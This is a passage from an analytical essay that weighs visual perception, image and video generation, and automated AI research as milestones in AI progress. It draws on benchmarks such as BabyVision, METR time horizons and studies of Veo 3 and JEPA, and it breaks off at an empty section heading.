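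Histories of the boom start with AlexNet rather than with speech recognition on phone calls partly because AlexNet's improvement was somewhat larger, a 42% cut in the error rate compared with 32% for speech. The contest probably mattered more, because many groups had spent years on the same photographs and could all see on the same day how far behind they were. That is a good argument for public benchmarks but a weaker one for vision, since speech would probably have won most researchers over before long. The transformer, which was behind the next big jump, came out of research on translation.

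Image recognition did have effects of its own. LeCun credits it with the automatic emergency brakes that are now compulsory in new European cars, and says they have reduced frontal collisions by 40%. Many of these systems also use radar, so cameras don't account for all of the reduction, but the benefit is still larger than has been shown for most AI milestones. It counts towards economic effect and safety. The claim that vision made the rest of modern AI possible, however, depends on crediting the method behind image recognition rather than the capability itself.

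### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is surprising only if we judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes us. Seeing a cup feels effortless because a large part of the brain does it without our noticing, using machinery that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved so recently that we do it slowly, badly and with conscious effort.

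Moravec later estimated that the retina alone detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the part of the retina that does this, which suggests that matching it would take 100 trillion. When Moravec published the estimate in 1998, a good desktop computer could beat its owner at chess but ran only a few hundred million instructions a second, too few to match one retina.

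Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the argument further. Fish appeared about 550 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded from dates like these that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be "all pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

Vision's longer evolutionary history doesn't show that it is a harder problem than language. Eyes have evolved independently at least forty times, and language, as far as anyone knows, only once, so counting inventions instead of years would make language look harder. Both counts are probably weak evidence, since evolution doesn't solve problems in order of difficulty. Traits evolve when they help an animal reproduce and the parts they need are available.

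The history of AI doesn't fit Moravec's paradox very neatly either. Neural networks matched people at naming the objects in photographs in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT could hold a decent conversation. The paradox has held up much better for handling objects than for seeing. It also draws on a selection of tasks, leaving out the unremarkable ones that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, such as predicting wars.

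Even if perception is harder, that does not make it more important when importance is judged by what else a capability makes possible. A robot that could tie a fishing fly would be a major achievement in perception and control, but hardly anything else would become possible as a result.

The difficulty of visual perception is a better reason to treat it as a milestone if the question is when AGI will arrive. If a system has to match people at everything, AGI arrives only when the last capability does, and the hardest capability is likely to be last. Perception is therefore a plausible bottleneck for AGI defined to include physical work, though not for mathematics or software. Difficulty can also make a task better evidence of general intelligence if the task has no known shortcut. For example, a robot that could do a plumber's job in an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence.

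One version of Li's argument depends less on difficulty. Many scientists think that intelligence evolved from a loop of perceiving and acting, and Li calls spatial intelligence the "scaffolding" on which human thought rests. If so, a machine with language but no perception should understand little of what it writes. Yet GPT-3 did well after training only on text. Li could answer that the people who wrote that text could see, so the model got its perception second-hand. That is probably right, but it also means that a machine needs to perceive for itself only where nobody wrote down what they saw.

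### Four years of looking

LeCun has an argument for vision that doesn't depend on evolution. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries about one byte a second:

2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

LeCun puts a large language model's training data at 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. The two totals are practically the same, but a person reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would need about 300,000 years to read the text. LeCun concludes that a system trained on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence.

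The least certain number is the rate of one byte per second for each optic nerve fibre. In early 2024 LeCun used ten bytes, along with a smaller estimate for the text, and calculated that the child received 50 times as much data. The lower rate has better support. Researchers who recorded from guinea pig retinas in 2006 estimated that a human eye sends about ten million bits per second, or a little over one byte per fibre.

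A more serious objection is that most of what a child sees is repetition. One second in the kitchen looks almost exactly like the next, whereas pages in a textbook rarely repeat. LeCun replies that redundancy makes learning by prediction possible. Nothing can be learned from a string of random digits, because no digit helps predict any other.

The reply correctly shows that a learner can use redundant data, but it doesn't show that 10^14 redundant bytes contain as much information as 10^14 bytes of text. Four years of staring at a blank wall would send plenty of bytes down the optic nerve with little information in them. LeCun could also point out that the eye discards most of the repetition before the bytes are counted, because more than 100 million light-sensitive cells feed only a million nerve fibres. That helps his case a little, but the signal is still repetitive because a child sees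 the same kitchen every day.

A 1963 experiment also casts doubt on judging visual experience by the amount of data it provides. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. They spent the rest of their time in the dark. The kitten that walked learned to put out its paws when a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. The other did neither until it had been free to walk around for a while. A model that learns only from video is in a similar position to the kitten in the basket, because it doesn't control the movement it sees.

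People born blind are the best evidence against the argument. They miss the 10^14 bytes of visual data and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. They also learn much about seeing. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who raised her hands and felt above her head when someone told her to "look up", whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. She had worked out a sensible meaning for the word from language and touch.

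LeCun answers that touch is also a rich source of data. Helen Keller's case supports this, since she learned language mainly through touch. But touch supplies much less data than sight. The skin has about 230,000 nerve fibres for touch, and the two auditory nerves add about 60,000. If each fibre carried one byte per second, a blind child would receive about 1.7 × 10^13 bytes in four years, roughly a seventh of what comes through the eyes. This estimate could be a few times too high or too low, and it leaves out signals from muscles and joints. Still, a child can lose most of the data in LeCun's calculation without losing any general intelligence, so the volume of data can't be what matters.

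The remaining argument is about what text leaves out. KrASIA, a business news site, quotes LeCun as saying that most human knowledge "is not expressed in text", and contrasts this with Sutskever's description of text as "a projection of the world". Text seems to hold enough information for proving theorems but not for carrying a full tray through a crowd, so they can both be right. That is a good reason to want machines that learn from the physical world, but it doesn't favour vision over touch. Such machines would also need a way to learn from the data, and LeCun thinks predicting every pixel is the wrong one.

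### Spatial intelligence

Li calls the missing ability *spatial intelligence*, the capacity to grasp how things are arranged in space, imagine how they could change and act accordingly. People use it to park a car or catch a set of keys. Li describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark". According to the essay, the best multimodal models were rarely better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating an object. They couldn't get through mazes, spot shortcuts or predict basic physics, and AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

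Li also co-founded World Labs, which builds world models to fix these problems, so we should check the list. Some of the essay's other claims are shaky. Li writes that AI without spatial intelligence can't effectively drive cars, but robotaxis were already carrying paying passengers at the time. Li also cites Eratosthenes' measurement of the Earth as a discovery that text can't capture. Eratosthenes may well have needed a mental picture to have the idea, but one sentence can explain it: the sun was overhead in Syene and about 7 degrees off vertical in Alexandria, and 7 degrees is about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the cities.

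AI models have failed at visual tasks that people find easy. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 questions that need good eyesight and almost no knowledge. Many are like the puzzles in children's activity books, such as finding the odd one out, following a tangled line or counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

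Li was right about mazes, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 30% and the adults scored 95%. The model did even worse at counting blocks, scoring 20.5% against the adults' 100%. But "rarely better than chance" was too harsh a description of the best systems by then. Gemini 3 Pro chose the correct view of a three-dimensional object 67% of the time, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 correctly answered 70% of the questions about rotating patterns.

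The comparison with children made the headlines, but it is the weakest part of the study. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than that but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions. All the children also came from one school population. The comparison with adults, which used the full test, is much more solid.

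Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they compress the picture into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. A person would follow the line with a finger. If words were the whole problem, models that can draw their answers should do better. The best image generator in the study scored 18.3% on an adapted set of the questions and solved none of the mazes. The scoring was different, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the score for written answers, but it gives no sign that drawing fixes the problem.

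Scores then rose quickly. The table adds results from Alibaba's Qwen team and from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3* (2026), which also cover Moonshot's competitors. For the results in the last column, the model could write and run Python programs while it worked.

| System | BabyVision score without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 49.7% | – |
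| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |

By July 2026, eight months after Li's essay, the best model was within four points of the adults. How much that proves about visual perception depends on whether solving the puzzles with code counts. A program can crop and enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or solve a maze by marking every square it can reach from the entrance. If a capability is anything a system can do, these systems can do the puzzles. The column without code is more relevant to whether a model sees a line as a line. It is also more relevant to robots, which can't stop to write a program when a glass is falling off the table.

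Scores in that column have improved too. Qwen's model with 27 billion weights went from 28.9% to 65.7% in one release, without getting bigger. Chen and colleagues had found that larger models did only a little better, and suspected that progress would need new designs or new training. Since Qwen kept the same basic design, training probably explains most of the gain. That also supports Zhang's complaint that developers hadn't been training vision properly.

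But training can improve some visual skills much more than others. With the same release, Qwen's score on ERQA, a test of visual reasoning for robots, rose only from 62.5% to 65.5%, and its score on questions about everyday photographs rose by less than two points. Researchers at Alibaba and Moonshot AI helped write *BabyVision*, so both companies knew what sort of puzzle their models were failing. In July, every model still scored below 60% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic perception. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% without code and 46% with it, even though a question counted as solved if one of five attempts succeeded. Li's list is out of date on mazes, but the broader claim that machines see less reliably than they reason still looked right in the summer of 2026.

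### What developers pay for

Training on images takes money and computing power, and China's leading developers were split in 2026 over whether to do it for their main models. KrASIA reported that Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs on images and text together, an approach the industry calls *native multimodality*. The latest general-purpose models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent were still mainly text-based.

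Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that developers can train AI effectively without a world model or multimodality, but must get to multimodality eventually. KrASIA interprets the companies as agreeing about the long term but disagreeing about timing and cost. That seems plausible, because its sources expect the next models from Z.ai and Tencent to move towards native vision.

Developers who train models on images mostly cite practical uses and rarely mention evolution or child development. When Kimi K3 builds a website, it takes a screenshot of the result, looks for mistakes and changes the code, a process Moonshot AI calls "vision in the loop". The software company Puter tested this by introducing five visual faults into a page, and K3 found all five with no false alarms. A text-only model can rely on a separate vision model to describe the screenshot, which one researcher told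 KrASIA amounts to a blind model with a "smaller sidekick" that can see. The description leaves out some of what the screenshot shows.

One drawback of training on pictures is that they compete with text for the same weights. Researchers told KrASIA that adding visual data can make a model worse at language, programming or mathematics, and that they then have to keep adjusting the mixture. In Moonshot AI's experiments with Kimi K2.5, which kept the total number of tokens fixed, including a smaller share of images from the start gave better results than the usual recipe of adding a lot of them late in training. According to KrASIA, adding images later also made the model's text abilities drop for a while before they recovered. Yang's observation that pictures can make a language model less intelligent may therefore be partly explained by how many images were added and when.

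Alibaba's position in this split is less clear. Alibaba (2026) says that its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, "natively supports visual intelligence", but Qwen lists vision input as an extra feature of the hosted version, not of the weights it gives away. A company can apparently remove vision input from a model and still have a product that people want.

DeepSeek's results are the best evidence on whether developers need vision now. Its V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, about a tenth as many as Kimi K3, and can't process images. DeepSeek improved it through further training alone, after which only a handful of models, including K3, scored higher on a website-building leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena. Web design is among the most visual kinds of programming, so a small model without vision shouldn't have done so well if seeing the page were a bottleneck.

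## The case for image and video generation

On the modest view, generating images matters even less to the development of AI than interpreting them. Image generators, on this view, are a striking product that changed illustration and advertising, while the main progress in AI came from work on language and programming. OpenAI's decision to close its Sora video product for lack of computing power fits this view, and so does the history of computer vision. The best vision systems mostly learned by methods other than generating images, such as training on labelled photographs, as AlexNet did, or matching pictures to captions. Even Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) concede in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* that early attempts to train vision systems by generation lagged behind these methods.

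Their title states the stronger claim, which rests on an argument like the one for language:

1. To generate many different scenes correctly, a model has to represent objects, their geometry and how they move.
2. A model that represents these things can use them for other visual tasks when someone asks it to.
3. So generation can do for vision what predicting text did for language.

Premise 1 is plausible. In a generated video, a ball that rolls behind a sofa should come out the other side at the same size and speed, and there are too many possible rooms for a model to have memorised them all. A generator therefore needs some grasp of how scenes work. That grasp may not need to be very exact, because viewers rarely check whether every shadow points the right way, and a picture can convince them even when its geometry is wrong.

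### Does making a picture require understanding it?

People often support the argument with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This means that anyone who understands something can create it, but the argument depends on the reverse, that anyone who can create something understands it.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested the reverse and found many exceptions. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked, it said they had sketched only one. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 or its predecessor beat people at writing an answer but did worse at picking the right one from a list. The model OpenCLIP had to choose the image that matched a description. It was right every time when the other options were obviously wrong, but only about 69% of the time when they were subtly wrong.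 People did well on both.

The image half of the study is weaker than the language half because Midjourney drew the pictures and a separate system, OpenCLIP, interpreted them. The best image generators and interpreters of 2023 were different programs, so no single system failed to understand its own work. Midjourney's pictures also matched their descriptions less often than the interpreters picked the right picture. The paradox holds for images only if, as the paper assumes, an average person would draw worse than Midjourney.

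Newer models can both draw and answer in words, which allows a fairer test. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either way. One shows a few ducks and birds and asks the model to swap the two numbers, in a sentence or in a new picture. Another asks for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, by name or as a portrait. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 92% of the time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image:

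| Type of question | Right in words | Right as a picture | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% |
| Swapping quantities | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Editing instructions | 73.4% | 77.7% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 30.5% | 12.8% |

The model scored higher in words than in pictures in three of the four rows, the opposite of the 2023 pattern. That alone doesn't hurt the argument, since most people can recognise a friend they couldn't draw. The last row is more of a problem, because the model got more than half of the reasoning questions it answered correctly in pictures wrong in words. Two unrelated systems with the same scores would both be right on about 19% of the questions, but this model was right in both forms on only 12.8%. The exact figure may be off, because the same table lists another model as getting more reasoning questions right in both forms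 than in pictures, which is impossible. But Wang and colleagues also found that teaching a model a new fact through words often made little difference to its pictures, and vice versa, so a single network can evidently draw and describe without sharing much knowledge between the two.

### Letting the generator answer in pictures

Knowledge that is missing from a model's text output might still be present in the part that generates images. Gabeur and colleagues tested this by mixing a small amount of data from vision tasks into the usual training of Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers with a picture that a program can decode. For example, if it is told to colour every skateboard pure yellow, the program then collects the yellow pixels. For distances, the colour of each point represents how far away it is.

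Vision Banana labelled the pixels in street scenes more accurately than SAM 3, a leading specialist from Meta, averaging 69.9% to SAM 3's 65.2%. The score is the overlap between the area a model marks and the correct area, divided by the total area the two cover. A specialist trained on the same collection of street scenes scored 84.2%. Vision Banana also estimated distance to within 25% of the true value for 92.9% of points, against 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. It still generated images about as well as before. The modest view can't easily explain how so little extra training made an illustration tool competitive with the best vision systems.

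Perhaps the extra training supplied the skill, however little of it there was. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, removed that possibility by testing generators as they were, with nothing but a text prompt. Specialists remained more accurate on ordinary photographs. The table shows average overlap scores on harder material, where the first column uses descriptions that take some reasoning to match to an object:

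| System | Reasoning needed | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist in each column | 62.5% | 75.5% | 18.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 70.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 41.6% | 64.1% | 28.4% |
| FLUX.2-dev, compressed | 21.8% | 49.9% | 9.2% |

Google's model is far ahead of the specialist models on manga, which was presumably rare in the specialists' training data. But learning to generate images doesn't seem to be enough to learn to interpret them, since the other generators also make convincing pictures and didn't do well. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 couldn't produce a usable answer at all. Di and colleagues found that generators often failed by redrawing the whole scene or ignoring the instruction, so some of the gap may reflect how well the models follow instructions rather than how well they interpret images.

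Google's lead has another possible explanation. Nano Banana is a Gemini model, and Gemini models train on a great deal of text and on questions about images. Much of Vision Banana's understanding may therefore come from that training, and only its output format from image generation. Outsiders can't check this because Google keeps the model and its data private. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) repeats the approach with every component public, which should make it easier to find out where the ability comes from.

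### Eighteen thousand videos

Video tests premise 1 better than still pictures do, because a model also has to get motion right. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, September 2025), Google DeepMind researchers analyzed 18,384 generated videos. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and it produced an eight-second video. A viewer can then check whether the circle took a legal route.

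The researchers tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results themselves. The tasks ranged from sharpening blurred pictures to showing how to roll a burrito, and as far as they knew, nobody had trained Veo for any of them except removing noise. They measured seven more tasks in detail and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had released only about half a year earlier. Several of the changes were large:

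- **Mazes.** On a 5×5 grid, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts in 78% of mazes, up from 14% for Veo 2.
- **Counting animals.** Asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as chance. Veo 3 reached 93% within ten attempts.
- **Outlining objects.** Veo 3's overlap score was 0.74, about the same as Nano Banana's 0.73 but below that of a specialist.
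- **Analogies.** Veo 3 could complete a pattern in which an object changed colour or size. When the object was rotated or reflected, both versions did worse than chance.

Wiedemer and colleagues call the process "chain-of-frames", by analogy with a language model writing out its working. Each frame is a step that moves the circle a little further. However, Google's service uses a language model to rewrite the user's instructions, and that model probably solved the sudokus. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone.

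Success within ten attempts is a generous standard. A system that solved each maze only 14% of the time would solve about 78% of them at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78). For the 62 other tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model has the ability. That is a reasonable way to look for early signs of a skill, but someone who wants to use the skill needs to know which attempt is right. Results also depended on how the prompt was worded. On one task, which involved completing a random pattern to make it symmetrical, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points.

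### The same model, judged by its average

A month later, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable verdict on Veo 3. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 reasoning problems, chosen by five experts, in 12 categories including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Six models made six videos for each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every video from 0 to 4 on five measures.

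No model averaged as much as 2. Sora 2 came first with 1.72, and the standard version of Veo 3 got 1.45. Scores were lowest for following instructions, at 0.59 or less, and highest for visual stability. Kling, a Chinese model, had the highest stability score, 2.43, but got 0.01 for following instructions because its smooth videos had almost nothing to do with the problem.

Veo 3's mistakes fit the suspicion that it generates whatever looks right. It could trace a short path, rotate a simple shape by a small angle and show light reflecting plausibly. But it took wrong turns in mazes with many branches, drew gears that didn't mesh, and distorted medical scans when it was only supposed to zoom in. When it was supposed to manipulate a cucumber, it made a new one appear. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own but might be useful alongside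 a model that does the reasoning.

The two studies hardly contradict each other, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted the best of ten attempts on tasks that were often simple, while Guo and colleagues averaged six attempts on problems that experts had picked to be demanding. MME-CoF is limited because it is small, a language model did the scoring, and the total mixes correctness with things like a steady camera. That mixing raises the models' totals, so their reasoning was probably even worse than the totals indicate. The scores are also weak evidence of how reliable Veo 3 was on the 62 earlier tasks, which were mostly different problems.

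### Is this a GPT-3 moment?

In 2025 Wiedemer and colleagues thought a "GPT-3 moment for vision" was conceivable. By November 2026 some of the same researchers had a more detailed comparison. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) matches three stages of video models to three OpenAI language models:

| Stage | Language | Images and video |
|---|---|---|
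| Extra training adapts one model to new tasks | GPT-1 | Vision Banana and similar systems |
| The model follows an instruction without examples | GPT-2 | Veo 3 |
| The model learns from examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 |

To test the third stage, the researchers invented a task that the models were unlikely to have met in training. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the model has to scramble them:

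new red = 255 − old blue
new green = old green
new blue = (old red + 128) mod 256

Here "mod 256" means values wrap round to 0 after 255. When the prompt stated the rule but gave no examples, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 ways of arranging the prompt for still images, and using four examples instead of one reduced it further in 28.

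The next tests covered eight more familiar kinds of task. Examples helped a great deal with three of the four perception tasks (working out which way surfaces face, tracking people's joints and following an object through a video) and less with the fourth, judging distance. Gains on the reasoning tasks were less consistent. On a set of 50 visual puzzles, five examples lowered the error so slightly that the drop may have been chance. Extra examples sometimes worsened results on mazes and on predicting where a ball would roll, because the models blended the examples into the answer.

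The analogy with GPT-3 holds for how people can use these models. One model attempts many tasks, and a user can show it what to do when words aren't enough. These models are worse than specialist models, but so was GPT-3 on many tasks.

It is less convincing as an account of what the models learn. For the colour task, showing the model a single finished picture, without the original, helped almost as much as showing it both. Nobody can work out the rule from a finished picture alone, so the example must mostly have shown the model what the result should look like. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge this distinction between recognising a task and learning it, and say that better scores from more examples can't show which is happening. The same doubt applies to some of GPT-3's results, but GPT-3 also did arithmetic that it couldn't have copied.

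GPT-3's abilities came from text alone. Omni is multimodal, and Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples. If it wouldn't, the third stage depends partly on language. The range of tasks also differs, because translation, programming and legal drafting all produce text, whereas generating a video of someone repairing a tap doesn't repair it. Video models could still matter a great deal for robotics, but another system would have to turn their videos into movements.

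The researchers also ask whether intelligence develops along a common path in generative models, whatever data they are trained on. Two cases, language and video, are weak evidence for a general law, particularly when people who already knew the history of language models chose the stages for video. GPT-3 led within a few years to models that people used for most kinds of text. If the analogy is sound, video models should soon replace most specialist vision systems, but they hadn't as of November 2026.

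### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun thinks the whole approach is a mistake. "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world," he told an audience in Paris in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. As in Levine's example of the camera at a window, a model that has to predict every pixel of a street uses much of its capacity on details that can't be predicted, such as how each leaf will move, rather than on useful information, such as whether a bus is about to stop.

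Early video predictors handled unpredictable motion badly. If a leaf is equally likely to go left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blurred average of the two. Modern generators avoid the blur by generating one plausible movement in sharp detail. LeCun objects that they invent this detail. That is fine for a film, but a robot doesn't need to predict how leaves move.

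His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, uses that list to predict the encoder's output for a hidden part of the video, y. The loss compares the two lists and never involves the pixels of the hidden part:

L = |P(E(x)) − E(y)|²

Since the encoder is also trained, it can lower the loss by leaving out unpredictable details, such as the leaves, and keeping the bus. It could also lower the loss by giving the same list for every video, but the predictions would then be useless despite being perfect. Developers have to prevent this, for instance by computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the loss doesn't adjust directly.

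JEPA is one way to build a world model, which can be written as:

next state = f(current state, action)

A machine with a good f can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model, comparing each outcome with the goal, and carrying out the best sequence. A video generator can also be a world model if it takes actions as input, but it has to draw every state along the way. LeCun, who has long made this argument, has left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to build world models on the JEPA plan, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

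He offers as evidence that his V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in a video. Video generators can do something similar. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards, from finished video to noise, on real test videos of possible and impossible events, and recorded the numbers inside the network along the way. A simple classifier then used those numbers to predict whether each event was possible. It was right 81% of the time for the best generator and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2, compared with 50% for guessing. All three generators beat every JEPA model in the comparison, even though generators like these still make videos that break physical laws.

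There is reason to doubt the title's claim that the models "know more than they show". A generator makes its picture from the same internal numbers, so the picture may contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, checked this in models that generate human movement. With every classifier tuned equally, the hidden layers added almost nothing about balance or flight to what was in the model's own estimate of the finished movement, except early in the process for some properties. Ghorbani also examined one of the video models, whose compressed input had looked uninformative about physics, and found that one fixed mathematical step made the information readable.

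The same problem affects the comparison of 81% with 71%, which may partly measure how easy each network's numbers are to read, so it isn't strong evidence that generators understand physics better than JEPA does. But LeCun claimed that generation doesn't work, which is hard to reconcile with a generator that carries at least comparable information about what can and can't happen. He could still be right about wasted effort. Testing that would require training both kinds of model on the same videos with the same amount of computing and then having them plan.

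### Training on everything from the start

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on text, images and video in unknown proportions, so it is hard to tell what generation contributed. To address this, researchers at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, trained models from scratch on controlled mixtures of data in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The models predicted the next token for text and used a form of diffusion for images and video frames.

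Results from Tong and colleagues partly answer the worry that training on pictures makes a language model less intelligent, at least for small models before any later training. One model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model given plain video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model. The model given pictures with captions did slightly worse, which Tong and colleagues blame on the captions because they don't read like normal prose. All the models trained on visual data did a little worse on an unusual kind of text.

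The experiments on world models best support the stronger claim. The models had to predict what a robot would see after a given movement, then use those predictions to plan a route. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another experiment, a model did about as well when navigation data made up only 1% of its training as when it made up much more. It had learned most of what it needed for moving through space from general data.

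The study also provides evidence on whether drawing and seeing are one skill or two. Some of the models contained hundreds of small sub-networks and learned which ones to use for each piece of input. They used nearly the same sub-networks to describe a picture as to generate it, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer the researchers compared. This suggests more overlap between the two skills than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's mismatched answers do, although sharing sub-networks doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

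The results partly support LeCun's case against predicting pixels. The models normally generated the output of an encoder that had already learned to match pictures with text, and a decoder turned this into an image. This worked better than using the usual compressed images, both for drawing and for answering questions, which supports predicting something more abstract. But the models still used diffusion, and a version that worked on raw pixels came fairly close on the questions. The encoder is also a weakness in the design, because its training on captions introduced some language before the experiment began.

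For any given amount of visual data, adding text improved the generated images, while adding visual data made little difference to text. Someone who ranks visual generation first because it enables other capabilities would hope to find the reverse.

Larger models also need more visual data relative to text. In the standard design, the best amount of training data grows roughly as N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision, where N is the number of weights, so the ratio of visual data to text should grow as N^0.57. Compared with a model of one billion weights, one with 100 billion needs about 14 times as much visual data for each token of text, and one with a trillion needs about 51 times as much. Using many small sub-networks considerably narrows the difference between vision and language. Tong and colleagues estimate that, without these sub-networks, giving a trillion-weight model all the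 visual data it could use would take more computing than developers now use for training with text.

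## The case for automating AI research

The argument for ranking AI research above language and vision starts from the fact that progress in research can improve both, as a cheaper way of training models would. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

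Good's machine doesn't help rank milestones because, by definition, it has already passed all of them. The modern version of the argument requires only a system that is good at AI research, even if it is bad at other tasks. Such a system would speed up work on every other capability, which makes automating AI research a more consequential milestone than any one of them.

That last step conflates speeding something up with making it possible. People built image classifiers and chatbots without automated researchers, and given time they would presumably develop most of the remaining capabilities too. Automated research may therefore have little enabling power under the strict "but for" test. Whether it ranks first depends on how much it speeds up progress. A 10% speedup would make it a useful tool, while a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

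### Coding agents and longer tasks

An AI researcher writes code, runs experiments, chooses which experiments to run and sets the direction of the work. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls the judgement behind the last two "research taste". Research taste includes choosing a research direction (strategic taste) and deciding how to pursue it (tactical taste).

Coding agents now do much of the work of writing code and running experiments. A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer in a loop. The model writes a command or a change to a file, a program carries it out, and the output, perhaps an error message, goes back into the model's input. The agent runs experiments in mostly the same way. It starts a training run, monitors the loss and restarts the run if it crashes.

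METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures these agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software tasks that took anything from a few seconds to many hours, gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

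Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 results mentioned earlier, a little over two hours for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%, were for GPT-5. Those two points make b about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person eight hours.

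From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, well above that trend, but the range was 6 to 98 hours because the test had too few tasks that long. METR has since tried measuring the cost of the work. By July, agents were approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks similar to those at the leading laboratories.

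### The arithmetic of partial automation

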